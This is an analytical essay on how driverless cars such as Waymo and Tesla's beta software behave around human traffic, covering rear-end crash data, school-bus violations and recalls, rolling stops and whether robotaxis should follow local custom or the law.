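A driver may hit the car in front because that car did something surprising, or because the driver was not paying attention and would have hit any car. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, found that other vehicles rear-ended automated cars in early tests about twice as often as they rear-end conventional cars. The reports came from small test fleets and included very minor contact, so they do not describe current driverless taxis.

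*Understanding AI* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Waiting at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

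Drivers should expect to find cars waiting at lights and in queues, so surprise is an unlikely cause in 25 of these crashes. Surprise may have played a part in some of the other 23. In Phoenix, for example, a Waymo braked and changed lanes when a dog ran into the road, and the vehicle behind hit the Waymo. Another Waymo stopped because its software had detected a possible emergency vehicle, which may not have existed.

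*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) sorted 322 crashes in a similar way. In 33% of them, a vehicle rear-ended one that had stopped, and in 11% it rear-ended one that was slowing down. The second group is the first place to look for surprise, but the first group may also include it, because a car that brakes abruptly may stop before it is hit.

Jang looked for signs that unusual stopping inflates the number of rear-end crashes. When two vehicles travelling the same way scraped sides, the automated car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for a human-driven car in the same position. Automated cars seem to stop in situations where people keep moving. In rear-end crashes, however, automated cars were stationary less often than human-driven ones, 52% compared with 65%, so Jang found no evidence that unusual stopping inflates the number of these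 crashes. But this check cannot detect abrupt braking if the car is hit while still slowing down.

Some evidence suggests that slowing down matters. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) found that vehicles with automation were slowing down before an accident more often than human-driven vehicles. But nearly half of the 2,100 automated vehicles they studied had only driver assistance, so the finding may not apply to driverless taxis.

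Surprise therefore probably causes some rear-end crashes, but not enough to raise Waymo's rate above that of human drivers. Waymos might have even fewer crashes of this kind if they braked more predictably.

These figures also omit crashes that a car causes without being touched. To match police data, Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, so it leaves out the crash on US 101, where the SUV and the pickup hit each other. The police data likewise do not count human drivers as involved when they cause such crashes. The figures therefore do not show whether automated cars cause them more or less often than people do.

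### School buses

Drivers in the United States have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta turned out of a side street in front of such a bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove around it. NHTSA wrote to the company with concerns about "unexpected driving behaviors" near school buses. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

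Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a courtesy rule to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes classify itself as blocking the bus and move out of its way, even though it was required to stay stopped.

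Waymo validated a correction and installed it in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, then issued a formal recall in December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued. By late January 2026, the Austin district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026), and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had opened its own inquiry. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo installed the correction. This inquiry is not a finding that the correction failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

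This is the closest public example of false assurance, since the violations continued after the correction passed validation. But the recall report does not describe the validation, so it gives no reason to blame unrealistic simulated drivers in particular.

At least one of the later incidents also involved human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out what happened in Austin on 12 January:

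1. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus in another lane.
2. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.
3. A fourth vehicle passed the bus. The assistant then wrongly answered "No".
4. The Waymo drove past the bus, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Five of the six vehicles that broke the law were ordinary passenger vehicles. A policy cloned from recordings of that street at that moment would learn to pass the stopped bus. One incident does not establish a local convention, but it shows why human behaviour can be a poor standard. Waymo used this standard when it said that its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally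 passing school buses*. A car could meet that standard and still regularly pass stopped buses if enough people do so.

### Rolling stops

Many American drivers slow down at stop signs without fully stopping. In October 2020, Tesla added this behavior to a test version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Beta). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car could go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the user had enabled the feature, every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

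After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature. The company knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. Insurance Journal (2022) quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying "there were no safety issues". According to the recall report, however, entering a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. The absence of known crashes is weak evidence for either side without a record of how often cars used the feature.

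Copying a human convention helps when other people are relying on it. Tesla's conditions ruled out most of those people, so the rolling stop did little to help coordination. It mainly saved time, and it removed a safeguard for cases where the software failed to detect a pedestrian.

The main exception is the driver behind, who may hit the car when it stops because they expected it to roll through. Suppose this happens once in 100,000 full stops and causes 1 unit of harm on average. Suppose a rolling car hits an undetected pedestrian once in 5 million junctions and causes 100 units on average. The expected harm is then 0.00001 units for a full stop and 0.00002 for a rolling stop. Stopping is better overall, but a developer who only counted collisions would choose to roll, because stopping leads to 50 times as many.

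An anchor cloned from human driving could also introduce rolling stops. The developer can penalize this habit and still use the anchor for everything else, but must first know about the habit.

### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo has made its cars drive less passively. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the cars used to wait at stop signs even when they arrived at the same time as someone else. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive", because overly passive cars disrupt busy streets. A car may now cross a double yellow line to get round a delivery truck, as a human driver would.

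Witnesses described less welcome changes. Police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn. Another Waymo went through a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting for its turn. One resident heard from a friend about a Waymo that did not stop fully at an intersection, although Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. These are anecdotes, and some of the behaviour may have been errors rather than design choices.

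Waymo's crash figures show no sign that the change has made injuries much more common. The company estimated that it had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 170 million miles up to the end of 2025, and the figure was still 82% in June 2026. If its injury rate relative to human drivers had doubled during those six months, the overall reduction would have fallen to about 75%. A smaller increase might not show in the total, and the figures exclude near misses.

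### Follow the custom, obey the law or change the custom

The case for following local custom is that people can predict what the car will do. It is strongest where the law is silent or its rules conflict. In Ludwick's delivery truck example, the rules conflict because drivers are not supposed to cross the double line or obstruct traffic. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by *Understanding AI*, suggests that a robotaxi hit by another car in a no-stopping zone could be judged by whether the stop was legal or by whether a taxi would have stopped there. Following custom also risks having a whole fleet repeat a dangerous habit and make it more normal.

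Obeying the law protects people who rely on it, such as a child crossing in front of a school bus. The law is also public, so regulators can check whether a car complies. But a law-abiding car may surprise the drivers around it when most people follow a different custom. Obeying the law also does not guarantee that a car drives safely. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The Waymo had been travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, and the company says it braked to 6 mph before the impact. NHTSA (2026) notes that it was drop-off time and that other children were nearby. A careful local driver might have gone more slowly, but no investigation has yet established whether the car should have.

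A fleet could also try to move everyone to a safer convention. Suppose a driver gains 1 by following closely at stop signs but loses 10, on average, if the car in front stops fully. Following closely is worthwhile as long as fewer than 10% of cars stop fully. Below that level, other drivers have no reason to change, and cars that stop fully are at greater risk of being hit from behind. This danger is greatest at the beginning, when a new fleet is small. Once more than 10% of cars stop fully, drivers leave more room, and a full stop becomes safer for everyone.

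Making automated cars recognizable could avoid some of this danger. If drivers know that a particular kind of car always stops, they can leave room behind it without changing how they follow other cars. This would create a separate convention for automated cars, which would work only if people can identify the cars and the cars keep behaving the same way.

### Who adapts and who bears the cost

Some people have noticed how Waymos drive. Two police officers in San Bruno were discussing how human the cars' driving had become when they saw the illegal U-turn. A pedestrian told Bindley he was "taken off guard" when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. He guessed that the company had made its software more aggressive. Such accounts suggest that people form expectations about the cars, but they do not show how many people have these expectations or whether having them makes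 people safer.

Crash totals are not enough to answer this question, because software and people's habits change at the same time. A better test would compare how closely drivers follow recognizable automated cars with how closely they follow unmarked ones running the same software.

Software updates make it harder for people to adapt to automated cars. A person may take months to learn that a Waymo will wait, and a single release can then change the behavior of thousands of cars within days or weeks. Unlike one human driver's bad habit, the release that caused the school-bus violations affected the whole fleet.

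Adapting to an agent burdens people even when it prevents crashes. In Carroll and colleagues' cooking game, people learned to step out of the way of agents that would not change their route. On a road, people may adapt to a self-driving car by waiting longer at a crossing or leaving a bigger gap. The car's safety record then improves partly because of their effort, which crash figures don't measure.

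People outside the car also bear much of the physical risk. In Jang's data, 52% of driverless cars in crashes had no passengers, so anyone hurt in those crashes was outside the driverless car. Bus passengers and schoolchildren have no say in how a company's cars drive. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were arriving at or leaving school. Waymo said it would not suspend service in Texas because it believed its updates had made the cars safe enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

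Penalties can make the company bear some of the consequences of its cars' violations. Austin's school district issued $300 tickets, but in December 2025 police in California still could not ticket a driverless car, although a change in the law was coming. Even where police can issue tickets, a fine for each violation costs a large company little. A recall requires the company to fix the whole fleet, but in Austin the recall came only after the cars had repeatedly driven past children.
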